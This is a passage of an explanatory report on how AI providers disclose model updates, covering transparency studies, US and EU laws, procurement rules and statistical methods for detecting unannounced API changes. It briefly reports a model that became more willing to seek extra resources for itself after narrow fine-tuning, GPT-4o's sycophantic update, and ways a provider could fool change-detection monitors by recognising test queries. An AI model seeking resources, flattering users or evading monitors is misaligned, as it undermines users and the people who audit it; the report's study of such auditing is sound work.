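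A model's retirement date depends on the host. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its API on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September 10. A history based only on Anthropic's notices would record the model as retired while some people could still use it.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is an older and broader study of what AI companies disclose, on topics ranging from training data to energy use. Two people independently scored each of 13 companies on 100 indicators, agreeing on 89.4% of the scores and settling the rest by discussion. The team then sent each company its scores and considered its response before finalizing them. This is a stronger check than Abraham and Bucknall's audit, but the scores are for models from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's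 o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect harder questions, since the team kept only nine indicators unchanged and raised the standard for several others. But companies averaged 69% on the indicators about releases, which include whether a company publishes a change log and whether it discloses a protocol for versioning and retiring its model.

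The two studies give different impressions of how well companies document changes, largely because they ask different questions:

| What the studies looked for | Abraham and Bucknall | Wan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A changelog | 8 of 9 companies | 13 of 13 companies |
| Notes on behavior changes in individual versions | 3 or 4 of 9 | No separate indicator |
| Information on versions | 5 of 9 document a fixed version | At least 6 of 13 disclose no versioning protocol |
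| The snapshot behind the chatbot | 0 of 7 | No indicator |
| A way to match an API response to a published test | 0 of 9 | No indicator |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | No separate question | 1 of 13 |

Wan and colleagues can therefore give a company full credit for a change log that mostly announces new models. The last row shows that only IBM published enough for outsiders to reproduce its risk tests. Auditors could not fully repeat the other 12 companies' tests even if they knew exactly which version to test.

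The Index also has indicators for numerical precision and system prompts. A company earns the system prompt point if it discloses the default prompt for just one of the ways it distributes its model. Anthropic earned it, even though its archive leaves out the prompts for Claude Code.

### What neither study measures

Neither study measures how much a chatbot's answers changed, checks whether the results in a card are accurate, or estimates how many changes a company left out of its notes. A company that announced half of its updates could receive the same point for having a changelog as one that announced all of them.

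Abraham and Bucknall exclude changes to weights, system prompt contents and request routing, because outsiders generally can't observe them. A low score in their study means a company disclosed little, not that it changed its models often or tested them badly.

They suggest that future studies follow companies continuously and calculate, for example, what share of deployed versions has no changelog entry. Outsiders could do this for versions that appear by name in an API. For changes made under an unchanged name, outsiders would first need to know how many changes the company had made, including unannounced ones.

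## What does the law require providers to say about changes?

Companies largely decide what goes into their release notes, and outsiders can't count the changes a company leaves out. A law could force a company to disclose those changes. As of December 2026, laws in California and the European Union require AI developers to document some changes to their models, and a similar law takes effect in New York on January 1, 2027. US federal agencies can also demand information from the companies they buy from.

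Most of these duties apply only when a change is "substantial" or "material". They mainly concern the model itself and its most dangerous uses, and much of the information goes to officials or customers instead of the public.

### California's "substantially modified" models

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward that total, so updates can push a model over the threshold.

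A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report gives the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers can meet the requirement by including this information in a system card.

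SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that includes its own criteria for when a modification requires a new report. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required report or breaks its own framework. But a company whose criteria require new reports only for major changes would be hard to penalize if it follows them.

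The law's definition of catastrophic risk encourages a high bar for which changes a framework covers. The definition is limited to single incidents in which weapons, cyberattacks and other serious crimes, or a model escaping control, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A framework built around such events could easily leave out a change like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic in April 2025.

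A required report doesn't have to compare the new version with the old one, so readers would learn that a modified model exists and when it came out, but not necessarily which answers had changed. The California Legislature was stricter about edits to the framework, requiring a large developer that materially modifies it to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

An older California law applies more broadly, covering whole generative AI systems as well as models. It requires developers to post documentation about their training data before they make a system, or a substantial modification to one, available to Californians. The documentation covers only the training data, so it would not explain a new instruction or a more sensitive safety classifier.

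### New York's version

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought the law close to California's.

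The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same computing threshold and the same undefined phrase, "substantially modified". It also leaves large developers to explain how they apply the phrase. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in its Department of Financial Services. They must renew it every two years, or sooner if there is a "material change" to the information in it. The required information is about the company, such as its owners, addresses and contacts, so a developer could replace every model it offers without triggering an early renewal.

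The more important difference from California is that New York's new office can write rules. The New York State Senate text lets it consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency. The office could try to use this power to define "substantially modified" or require a public log of changes without a new statute. A company might argue that a log of ordinary changes in tone goes beyond the law's focus on catastrophic risk.

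Congress could also override both states. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft that would also override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. Under its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it.

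### Documentation in the European Union

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date, covering how they trained and tested the model and the test results. They must give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Providers must also give businesses that build on the model a separate set of information about its capabilities and limits. They must publish a summary of the training content, but they don't have to publish the technical documentation.

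Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. Their providers must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its transparency chapter fill in a standard documentation form and update it when the information changes, including for new versions of the same model. They keep earlier versions of the form for ten years after the model's release. This creates a kind of revision history, but the public has no right to read it.

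Under the code's safety chapter, a company that provides a model with systemic risk sends the AI Office a separate document, the Model Report, which includes the system prompt. The company must update the report if a change materially undermines its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. More training, new tools or more computing power for each answer could do this. For its most capable models, the company generally also sends an update at least every six months.

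These rules cover more kinds of change than California's, but they still leave the company to judge which changes matter. Abraham and Bucknall criticize governance frameworks for using terms such as "material change" and "substantial modification" without tying them to clear behavioral thresholds. They identify one numerical threshold in the Commission's guidelines, but it is based on computing power and mainly addresses fine-tuning.

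That threshold only helps decide when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties. The usual test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Editing a system prompt uses no training computation, so it could never reach the threshold, however much it changed the answers.

### What federal agencies can ask for

The US government can also set conditions as a customer. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, tells agencies to make sure the language models they buy are truthful and politically neutral. It doesn't apply to national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

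The memo requires agencies to ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, user guides, a way to report biased answers, and a model, system or data card. System prompts are on a longer, optional list with content filters and the results of bias tests, so an agency can comply without seeing the prompt.

The memo is even weaker on changes after purchase. A footnote tells agencies to "consider requiring" updated disclosures when a vendor adds new features or components. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. Hickok (2026) criticized the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies need to amend only where practicable.

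The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, has proposed much more specific terms. It published a draft contract clause, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), on June 17 and took comments until August 3. The draft had no legal force, and GSA planned to use the comments to decide what to do next.

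Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, describe several deadlines in the draft:

| Event | When the contractor must notify the government |
|---|---|
| A planned material change, such as adding, replacing or materially changing a language model | 30 days before |
| A change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers worse or less truthful | Within 7 days of identifying it |
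| An emergency or unplanned change | Immediately |
| Withdrawal or replacement of a model | 30 days before, with access to both models for a trial period |

Each notice would describe the change, its drawbacks, how the company evaluated it and whether the company could reverse it. This is more than OpenAI published in any of its nine recent updates to existing models. But the notice would go to the official managing the contract, not to the public.

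An earlier draft, from March 2026, was more precise about the trial period. It would have given agencies access to both the old and new versions for 30 days after a major release and 15 days after a minor one (Holland & Knight, 2026). Agencies could have used that time to ask both versions the same questions.

The seven-day deadline starts only when someone identifies the change. Anthropic's routing fault began on August 5, 2025, and users were complaining before the company understood the cause. A contractor in the same position could have given the government bad answers for weeks without missing the deadline.

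Contractors also objected that they often can't see the changes they would have to report. In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued that many contractors build on another company's model and can't force that company to give them advance notice of changes. The trade group suggested that GSA negotiate terms with the major AI companies itself. The objection is persuasive, since even companies that run their own models have struggled to detect changes, but it is a reason to put the reporting duty on the model's provider rather than abandon it.

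The draft would also let the government run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety without revealing the questions. Keeping the questions secret would make it harder for companies to train their models to pass. The government could also use the tests to collect dated evidence of changed answers, but nobody else could check that evidence without the questions.

### A prompt edit before an election

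Suppose a provider edits its chatbot's system prompt a month before an election. The chatbot used to compare the candidates' records when asked, but now it declines and links to each candidate's website. Millions of voters get a different answer, although the model's weights and name haven't changed.

None of these rules clearly requires the provider to tell the public:

| Rule | Would the edit require notice? | Who would receive it? |
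|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Almost certainly not, unless the company's own framework covers such edits | The public |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, unless the state adds a rule | The public |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably not at once, but the new prompt could appear in a later Model Report | The AI Office |
| OMB memo | Only if an agency had asked for prompts and updates | That agency |
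| GSA's draft clause | Possibly, if the edit affected a government service | The contracting official |

SB 53 arguably covers prompts, because the California Legislature defined an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" and a chatbot's standing instructions could be considered part of such a system. But SB 53 identifies frontier models by the computation used to train them, and a model receives prompts after training. Even if a court accepted the broader reading, the company could argue that a refusal to compare candidates has no bearing on catastrophic risk.

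SB 53 also bans false statements, but only about catastrophic risk and the company's compliance with its framework. If journalists noticed the new refusals and the company denied changing anything, the denial would probably not break this law.

In Europe, disclosure could come too late to be useful to voters. The Code of Practice treats harmful manipulation of large populations as a systemic risk, so an instruction to deceive voters might require an immediate update to the Model Report. An instruction to refuse and link to official campaign websites is much less likely to require one, so the AI Office might not see the new wording until a routine update months after the election.

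GSA's draft comes closest to covering the edit. As Letson and colleagues point out, it lists system prompts among the methods that contractors must not use to introduce partisan judgments. It is less clear whether the draft's notice rules apply. The 30-day rule covers a material change to a language model, but the draft defines a language model by its training, so a prompt edit might not count. The seven-day rule covers any change that materially increases bias, and people could disagree about whether the edit does. The chatbot treats all the candidates alike, but its refusal may hurt a little-known challenger more than a famous incumbent.

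The contractor would make that judgment first. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement complained that there is no objective test for "neutral, nonpartisan", and asked GSA to adopt one or refer to an established evaluation method. Without a test, two contractors could make the same edit and disagree about whether to report it.

The edit might not reach the government's version, because providers can give their consumer apps different instructions from their business services. In that case, even a strict purchasing rule would not require the provider to give notice that the public's chatbot had changed.

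### How medical-device rules handle planned changes

US regulators have dealt with a similar problem in medical software. A manufacturer normally needs a new Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For software that improves through repeated retraining, this could mean a new application for each important update.

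In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes when it applies to sell the device, and the FDA reviews them along with the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application.

The FDA's guidance divides a plan into three parts. The first lists the specific changes. The second explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain and test the software, and release the update. It also states the results the updated software must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, alone and in combination.

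For example, the plan for software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might let the manufacturer release a version retrained on images from a new type of scanner, if that version still finds at least 95% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. Using the software to look for tumors would need a separate review because it would be a new purpose.

The guidance also recommends that manufacturers tell users about the plan in the device's labeling and update the labeling as they make changes. If a manufacturer makes a significant change outside the plan without FDA review, selling the device can become illegal.

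This approach works for medical software because the device has a defined purpose and the manufacturer can usually measure whether an updated version still serves that purpose. Doctors can establish which patients had strokes, so "better" and "worse" have agreed meanings. The FDA also has bargaining power because the manufacturer needs its permission to sell the device and can update it more freely by agreeing to a plan.

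A general chatbot has no single purpose, and no US agency has equivalent authority to approve its ordinary updates. Such a plan would still suit some election questions. A provider could commit in advance to test every prompt edit on polling dates, registration deadlines and identification rules, and to withdraw any edit that lowered accuracy below a stated level. If an edit also changed whether the chatbot compares candidates, there would be no correct answer to test that part against. A rule could require the provider to publish the old and new wording of that part, but not to prove that the new answer is better.

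## Can outsiders detect a change that nobody announced?

No rule now in force clearly requires a provider to tell the public when it edits a chatbot's instructions. Outsiders can look for such changes by repeatedly sending a service the same questions. Facchini's investment test did this for one kind of bias, but each run took thousands of calls. Other researchers have developed checks cheap enough to run every hour. These can show that a service has changed, but not what changed or whether it matters to users.

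### Comparing two sets of answers

Statisticians call detecting an unannounced change a two-sample problem. A tester collects one set of answers before a possible change and another after it, then works out whether an unchanged service could plausibly have produced both.

Suppose a tester asks "Who leads country X?" ten times in June and ten times in July. The chatbot names President A nine times in June and three times in July. To check whether chance could explain that gap, the tester can use a permutation test, which repeatedly splits the 20 answers at random into two groups of ten. A gap of six or more appears in about 2% of the splits, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the chatbot had named A only eight times in June, a gap as large as the observed one would appear in about 7% of the splits, above the usual 5% cutoff. Most of the methods below use some version of this test.

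A test that wrongly signals a change 5% of the time would produce about 440 false alarms a year if it ran every hour. Continuous monitoring therefore needs a much stricter cutoff or a way to combine evidence from many tests.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied the two-sample idea to longer pieces of text. They gave models 25 unfinished snippets from Wikipedia and collected about ten continuations of each from two sources. They then compared the continuations in pairs, counting the positions where both had the same token:

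distance = (average match within set 1) + (average match within set 2) − 2 × (average match between the sets)

If both sets come from the same model, the distance should be close to zero. In trials with known changes, such as quantization, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting the change, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It could also detect light fine-tuning on computer code, even though it used only Wikipedia text. It was much worse at telling 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones.

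In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested four of Meta's Llama models as offered by nine companies, for a total of 31 combinations of model and company, or endpoints. Anyone can download Llama's weights, so the researchers had genuine copies to compare with. Eleven endpoints differed from Meta's version, and each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did.

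These results show that some hosts' versions differed from the original, but they don't establish that any version changed over time, since a host could have run its own variant from the start. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test, but the researchers did not share the results with any of the companies before publication.

Outsiders have no copy of a closed model such as GPT-6, so they can only compare its current answers with older ones. Someone must have saved those older answers before the change.

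### Log-probability tracking

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a much cheaper approach. Some APIs return log probabilities along with the reply. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the 5 to 20 most likely next tokens.

Log probabilities contain far more information than the reply itself. In the earlier example, the model gave one politician's name 88% of the time. If that fell to 80%, a tester reading only the replies would need more than 300 answers from each date to have a good chance of noticing. With log probabilities, a handful of requests could be enough.

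The method works as follows:

1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token in reply.
2. Record the log probabilities that the API reports.
3. Repeat this to build up one set of samples, then collect a second set later.
4. Average each token's log probability within each set.
5. Find the difference between the two averages for each token, ignoring whether it is positive or negative, and average these differences across all n tokens: S = (1/n) Σ |a_i − b_i|.
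6. Shuffle the samples between the sets to see how often chance produces an S at least as large.

The averages are necessary because the numbers fluctuate even when the provider changes nothing. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly alter the calculation. Successive requests may also go to different chips.

To measure their method's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues altered five small open-weight models in 290 ways. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights using one example. It also reliably detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand, while Model Equality Testing became reliable only when half the weights were removed.

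They then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months, collecting over 1.7 million responses. They flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven providers. To avoid false alarms, they flagged a change only if S was large and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average.

Thirty-four of the 37 changes affected open-weight models. Most of the endpoints ran such models, but those endpoints also changed more often. The seven companies hosting open-weight models had about 1.1 changes per endpoint per year, compared with about 0.3 at OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure. People who use a hosted copy of an open-weight model still depend on what the host does with it.

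The monitoring flagged no changes on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. That is reassuring about those API models during those months, but the monitoring didn't cover ChatGPT. The result also doesn't contradict Facchini's finding that a GPT-4.1 snapshot gave different results a year apart, because most of that year came after the monitoring ended.

Nobody has confirmed most of the 37 changes. Chauvin and colleagues had asked some providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

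At least one flagged change may have made little difference to users. On an endpoint run by the host Chutes, the reported tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer.

The method's main limitation is access to log probabilities. Only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many providers, returned them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) includes a March 2025 survey in which Anthropic's API did not return them at all. Providers can also make the method more expensive by requiring longer replies. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens per reply from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

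### When an API returns only text

Several of the same researchers then developed a method that needs no log probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) search for "border inputs", which are prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first output token.

Low temperatures make these ties very sensitive to small changes. Suppose two tokens have equal scores, so each appears half the time, and an update raises one score by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the split becomes 51 to 49, which is almost impossible to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it becomes more than 99 to 1. But if one token is already well ahead, the model produces it every time at a low temperature, before and after the update, so the tester can't see the change.

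To find border inputs, the researchers send very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those whose replies differ. Rounding and small hardware fluctuations make exact ties common enough to use, although they should be rare in theory. The researchers found at least one border input on 102 of 131 inexpensive endpoints. They then sample each chosen prompt 50 times as a baseline. Each later check needs only five prompts, sent three times each.

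The table compares the methods on deliberately altered models. A method's accuracy score is the chance that it rates a changed model as more different from the original than an unchanged one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | What the API must return | Accuracy score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | Text | 0.88 | $332 |
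| Model Equality Testing | Text | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | Text | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. The border-input score comes from a later test on nine models instead of five, so small differences in accuracy mean little. The researchers designed both the benchmark and the two cheapest methods. The cost differences are still large enough to matter. One earlier attempt at daily benchmarking ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

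A live trial checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different Mistral model with 14 billion parameters. The method therefore detected a real replacement, but one that the company had announced.

Border inputs may be less useful for the newest models. The researchers could not test two endpoints because the API hid the model's reasoning, including the first token it produced. The method also works best at temperatures near zero, a setting that developers can't choose for GPT-6 Astra.

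### Hardware changes that look like updates

A sensitive test can also react to changes unrelated to the model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests, converts the replies to numbers representing their meaning, and compares those numbers with a baseline. The monitor adds up the evidence from successive checks before reporting a change.

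In controlled trials, the monitor detected a new model, quantization and a switch of server software at the next check. A reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 hourly checks to detect. In December 2025 the monitor flagged a change at the host Parasail that did not involve a new model. Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

Some services vary too much for the idea of a single change to be useful. In November 2025, the monitor signaled a change at almost every check of the Kimi K2 model on DeepInfra, but none on the service run by Moonshot, the model's developer.

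Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change that affects outputs, whatever its cause, because such a change could prevent researchers from reproducing a result. This rule is reasonable for a fixed snapshot that developers have chosen for its consistency. If it applied to every service, providers could publish so many notices about hardware that readers would miss the important ones. An alarm is more useful as a reason to test the answers more fully than as grounds for a notice.

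### Changes the tests can miss

Cai and colleagues studied how a dishonest provider could replace an advertised model with a cheaper one, such as a quantized version of the same model, and avoid detection. Software trained to recognize models by their writing style had distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy in earlier work, but it did no better than guessing when comparing a model with its quantized version. Ordinary benchmarks did little better, with Llama 3 70B scoring 78.2% on a general-knowledge test and its quantized version 77.8%.

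A provider could also send only some requests to the cheaper model. When a quantized model supplied 20% of the answers, Model Equality Testing detected it about as often as it raised false alarms. The test could also miss an accidental change that affects few requests, as Anthropic's 2025 routing fault did for weeks. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses this problem by estimating what share of a reseller's answers comes from a substitute model.

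A provider that recognized test questions could answer them with the genuine model and use the cheaper one for everybody else. An hourly request containing only the letter "x" would be easy to spot. Chauvin and colleagues respond that this could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that getting caught would hurt a company's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Testers can also vary their questions or keep them secret. Border inputs suit this approach because they differ from model to model, so each tester has to find a new set anyway.

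Few detection methods have been tested against a provider trying to evade them. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test designed to be hard to notice, but it had not been tried against a provider that knew how it worked. The test also requires a genuine copy of the model, so it can't be used on closed models.

Passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is unchanged than failing is that it has changed. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Model Equality Testing on unofficial resellers and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers statistically different from those of OpenAI's API. The paper warns that a pass would not have proved the reseller honest, because the test covers only the sampled questions.

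Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted execution environments, which are protected parts of a chip that can certify which software and weights they are running. Outsiders would not have to rely on a provider's own report of a secret model's hash. In a trial with a small Llama model handling 64 requests at once, the protection reduced total output by less than 3%. But the provider would have to install the system and let outsiders check its certificates, and users would have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

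### Testing the chat apps

All these methods rely on an API, but most people use an app. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured how much that matters by sending the same questions from nine benchmarks to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and to the closest matching API models, within seconds of each other.

The API models scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average than the apps. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 through the API. Adding publicly circulated copies of the apps' system prompts or adjusting temperature and reasoning settings did not reliably remove the gap. An API test can therefore give the wrong result for the app even when the tester tries to imitate the app.

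Wang and colleagues released software that automatically sends questions to the apps, so outsiders can monitor them directly. This is slow, because the researchers sent at most 150 questions every three hours to respect the providers' limits. At that rate, the 800 requests that Leshin and colleagues use for one check would take more than 15 hours.

Kirgis and colleagues tested the ChatGPT app by hand, with research assistants copying messages back and forth through 28 long conversations. They found that GPT-4o referred people to outside help 40 times as often in the app as through the API, a difference they would have missed by testing only the API.

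If testing an app directly is too expensive, an auditor can build a copy from the same model and instructions. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) warns that results from a copy may not apply to the real chatbot, especially if the auditor doesn't know the chatbot's instructions or the safeguards outside the model.

Personalization and routing limit even direct tests. Wang and colleagues turned off memory and opened a fresh browser profile for each trial, which made the results easier to compare but less like those of someone with months of saved chats. They also used the same network and subscription plan for all of a provider's accounts, but could not rule out that the provider was trying different versions on different accounts. A tester whose accounts were all in one group could miss a change limited to another group.

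### Terms of service and a safe harbor

Outside testers may also be breaking a contract. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Only Cohere's terms explicitly restrict it, prohibiting use of the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader rules against using their services to compete with them. A university researcher checking for changes isn't building a rival chatbot, so it is far from clear that these broader rules would apply.

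Abraham and Bucknall note that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under such a rule, and that press reports mentioned benchmarking as one of the concerns. The case involved a direct competitor, so it is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an academic. The terms have not stopped researchers from publishing months of hourly tests of OpenAI's and xAI's models, but a small group planning to monitor a service for years could still worry about losing its account after publishing an unwelcome result.

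To reduce that risk, Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbor for people who benchmark in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to explain their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. Abraham and Bucknall point to similar protections in copyright law, financial regulation and whistleblowing. They don't report any provider's response to the idea.

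If the safe harbor required testers to give notice before they began, a provider could watch for their questions, so notice after the test would be safer. Excluding commercial testers would prevent companies from using the safe harbor to study competitors, but it could also exclude independent monitoring businesses. Even with a right to test, providers would not have to return log probabilities, accept one-token requests or open their chat apps to automated questions.

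## Can changed answers be compared the way Wikipedia compares edits?

Regular testing can show that a service has changed, but a public record would also have to show which answers changed and how. Wikipedia does this for its articles with page histories and diffs. Both depend on how Wikipedia stores its text, and a chatbot has no equivalent store of answers.

### What Wikipedia's history contains

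When someone saves an edit, Wikipedia stores the full new text of the article as a revision and keeps the older revisions. According to the help page *Help:Page history*, an article's history lists each revision's date and time, the editor's username or IP address, and the editor's summary of the change. The help page's own history begins on September 20, 2004 and contains more than 500 changes.

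A Mintlify-hosted description of Wikipedia's underlying database shows one row for each edit, including the ID of the previous revision. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, documents software functions that return a revision's length and a hash of its content, so a program can detect a change without comparing the full texts.

Wikipedia's software makes a diff by comparing two stored texts and marking what appears in only one of them. The process is deterministic, so comparing the same two revisions in ten years will show the same differences. Any unmarked passage is identical in both versions. Each revision links to the one before it, so a reader can find the edit that introduced a sentence, the named account that made it and the stated reason.

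The stated reason for a Wikipedia edit may be vague or misleading, and the database can hide some revisions from ordinary readers. But people rarely have grounds to dispute what an article said on a given day.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Wikipedia can show how an article read in 2004 even if nobody looked at it that year. A chatbot, however, writes its answer to a question like "Who leads country X?" when somebody asks, so a history of its answers can show a change only if someone started collecting them beforehand.

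Wikipedia also has a finite list of articles, so its history can cover all of them. People can ask a chatbot an unlimited number of questions, and a small change in wording can produce a different answer. A record can therefore cover only a question panel, a fixed set of questions that testers put to every version. Answers to other questions may change even when no answer on the panel does.

Most changes to a chatbot's answers have no author, unlike edits to a Wikipedia article. When OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic, nobody had written the flattering replies or chosen which questions the update would affect. Training on one subject can also change a model's behavior in unrelated areas. In experiments by Kaplan, training a model on bad medical advice made it more willing to seek extra resources for itself, though an edit summary would have mentioned only medicine.

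Some parts of a chatbot do fit Wikipedia's model, because they are stored texts or lists:

| What someone compares | What the comparison gives | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | The exact words added and removed | Whether any answers changed |
| Behavior specifications | The exact words added and removed | Whether the model follows the new text |
| Lists of component versions | Which parts the provider replaced | What the new parts do differently |
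| Model weights, if someone has both copies | Every number that changed | What the changed numbers mean |
| Answers | An estimate of how the answers shifted | Any question outside the panel |

Willison's Git history of Claude's prompts already provides exact diffs for one company's texts. The last row of the table needs statistics instead.

### How chance affects a comparison

Suppose a chatbot has to answer yes or no to "Should country X lower its voting age to 16?" and says yes 70% of the time. Two answers from this one version differ if the first is yes and the second no, or the other way around. The chance of that is

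0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

A page that saved one answer a month and highlighted differences would therefore show a change 42% of the time, even if the provider never changed the chatbot.

Now suppose an update lowers the share of yes answers to 50%. The chance that an old answer and a new one differ is

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.50

The chatbot has become much less likely to support the change, but the rate of disagreement between paired answers has risen only from 42% to 50%. Two answers from the new version also disagree 50% of the time, so comparing single answers hardly distinguishes the update's effect from chance.

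This happens with any yes-or-no question. If the two versions say yes with probabilities p and q, an answer from one will differ from an answer from the other more often than two answers from the same version differ, on average, by exactly (p − q)². In this example, that is 0.2², or four percentage points. A ten-point shift in the share of yes answers would add only one point of disagreement.

It is better to ask each version many times and compare the two percentages directly. The number of answers needed from each version is approximately

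n = (a + b)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

where a depends on how rare false alarms must be and b on how reliably the test must catch a real change. With the usual 5% false-alarm rate, a is 1.96. For an 80% chance of catching the change, known as 80% power, b is 0.84. Detecting the shift from 70% to 50% then takes 91 answers from each version.

That is enough for one question, but a panel might have 1,000. If no answers changed, a test at the 5% level would still flag about 50 questions. If an update shifted the answers to 20 of the 1,000 questions by this much, the test would flag about 16 of those and about 49 that had not changed, so about three-quarters of the entries on the public list would be wrong.

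The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of questions. Testing each question at the resulting 0.005% level keeps the chance of any false alarm across the panel to at most 5%. The stricter level raises a to 4.06 and the number of answers needed to about 276 per question from each version. An entry in the record might then read "yes: 70% before, 50% after", with a margin of five or six points on each figure.

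For 1,000 questions, that comes to 276,000 answers per version. At an illustrative price of $10 per million output tokens, 300-token replies would cost about $830 per version. If the model also wrote 2,700 tokens of reasoning before each reply and the provider charged for them, the total would be about $8,300. Longer prompts, or a second model to classify the replies, would add to the cost.

Wang and colleagues sent questions to chat apps slowly enough to stay within the apps' limits. At that rate, testing an app with 276,000 questions would take 230 days, which is longer than most versions last.

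Testing in two stages would require fewer answers. Testers could first ask every question 91 times and apply the ordinary 5% test, then collect fresh answers only for the questions it flagged. If there were about 50, a strict second test would need 197 answers for each, bringing the total to about 101,000 per version. But a real shift from 70% to 50% would have to be detected by both tests, which lowers the chance of catching it from 80% to 64%. The second stage also needs fresh answers from the old version, which the provider may already have withdrawn.

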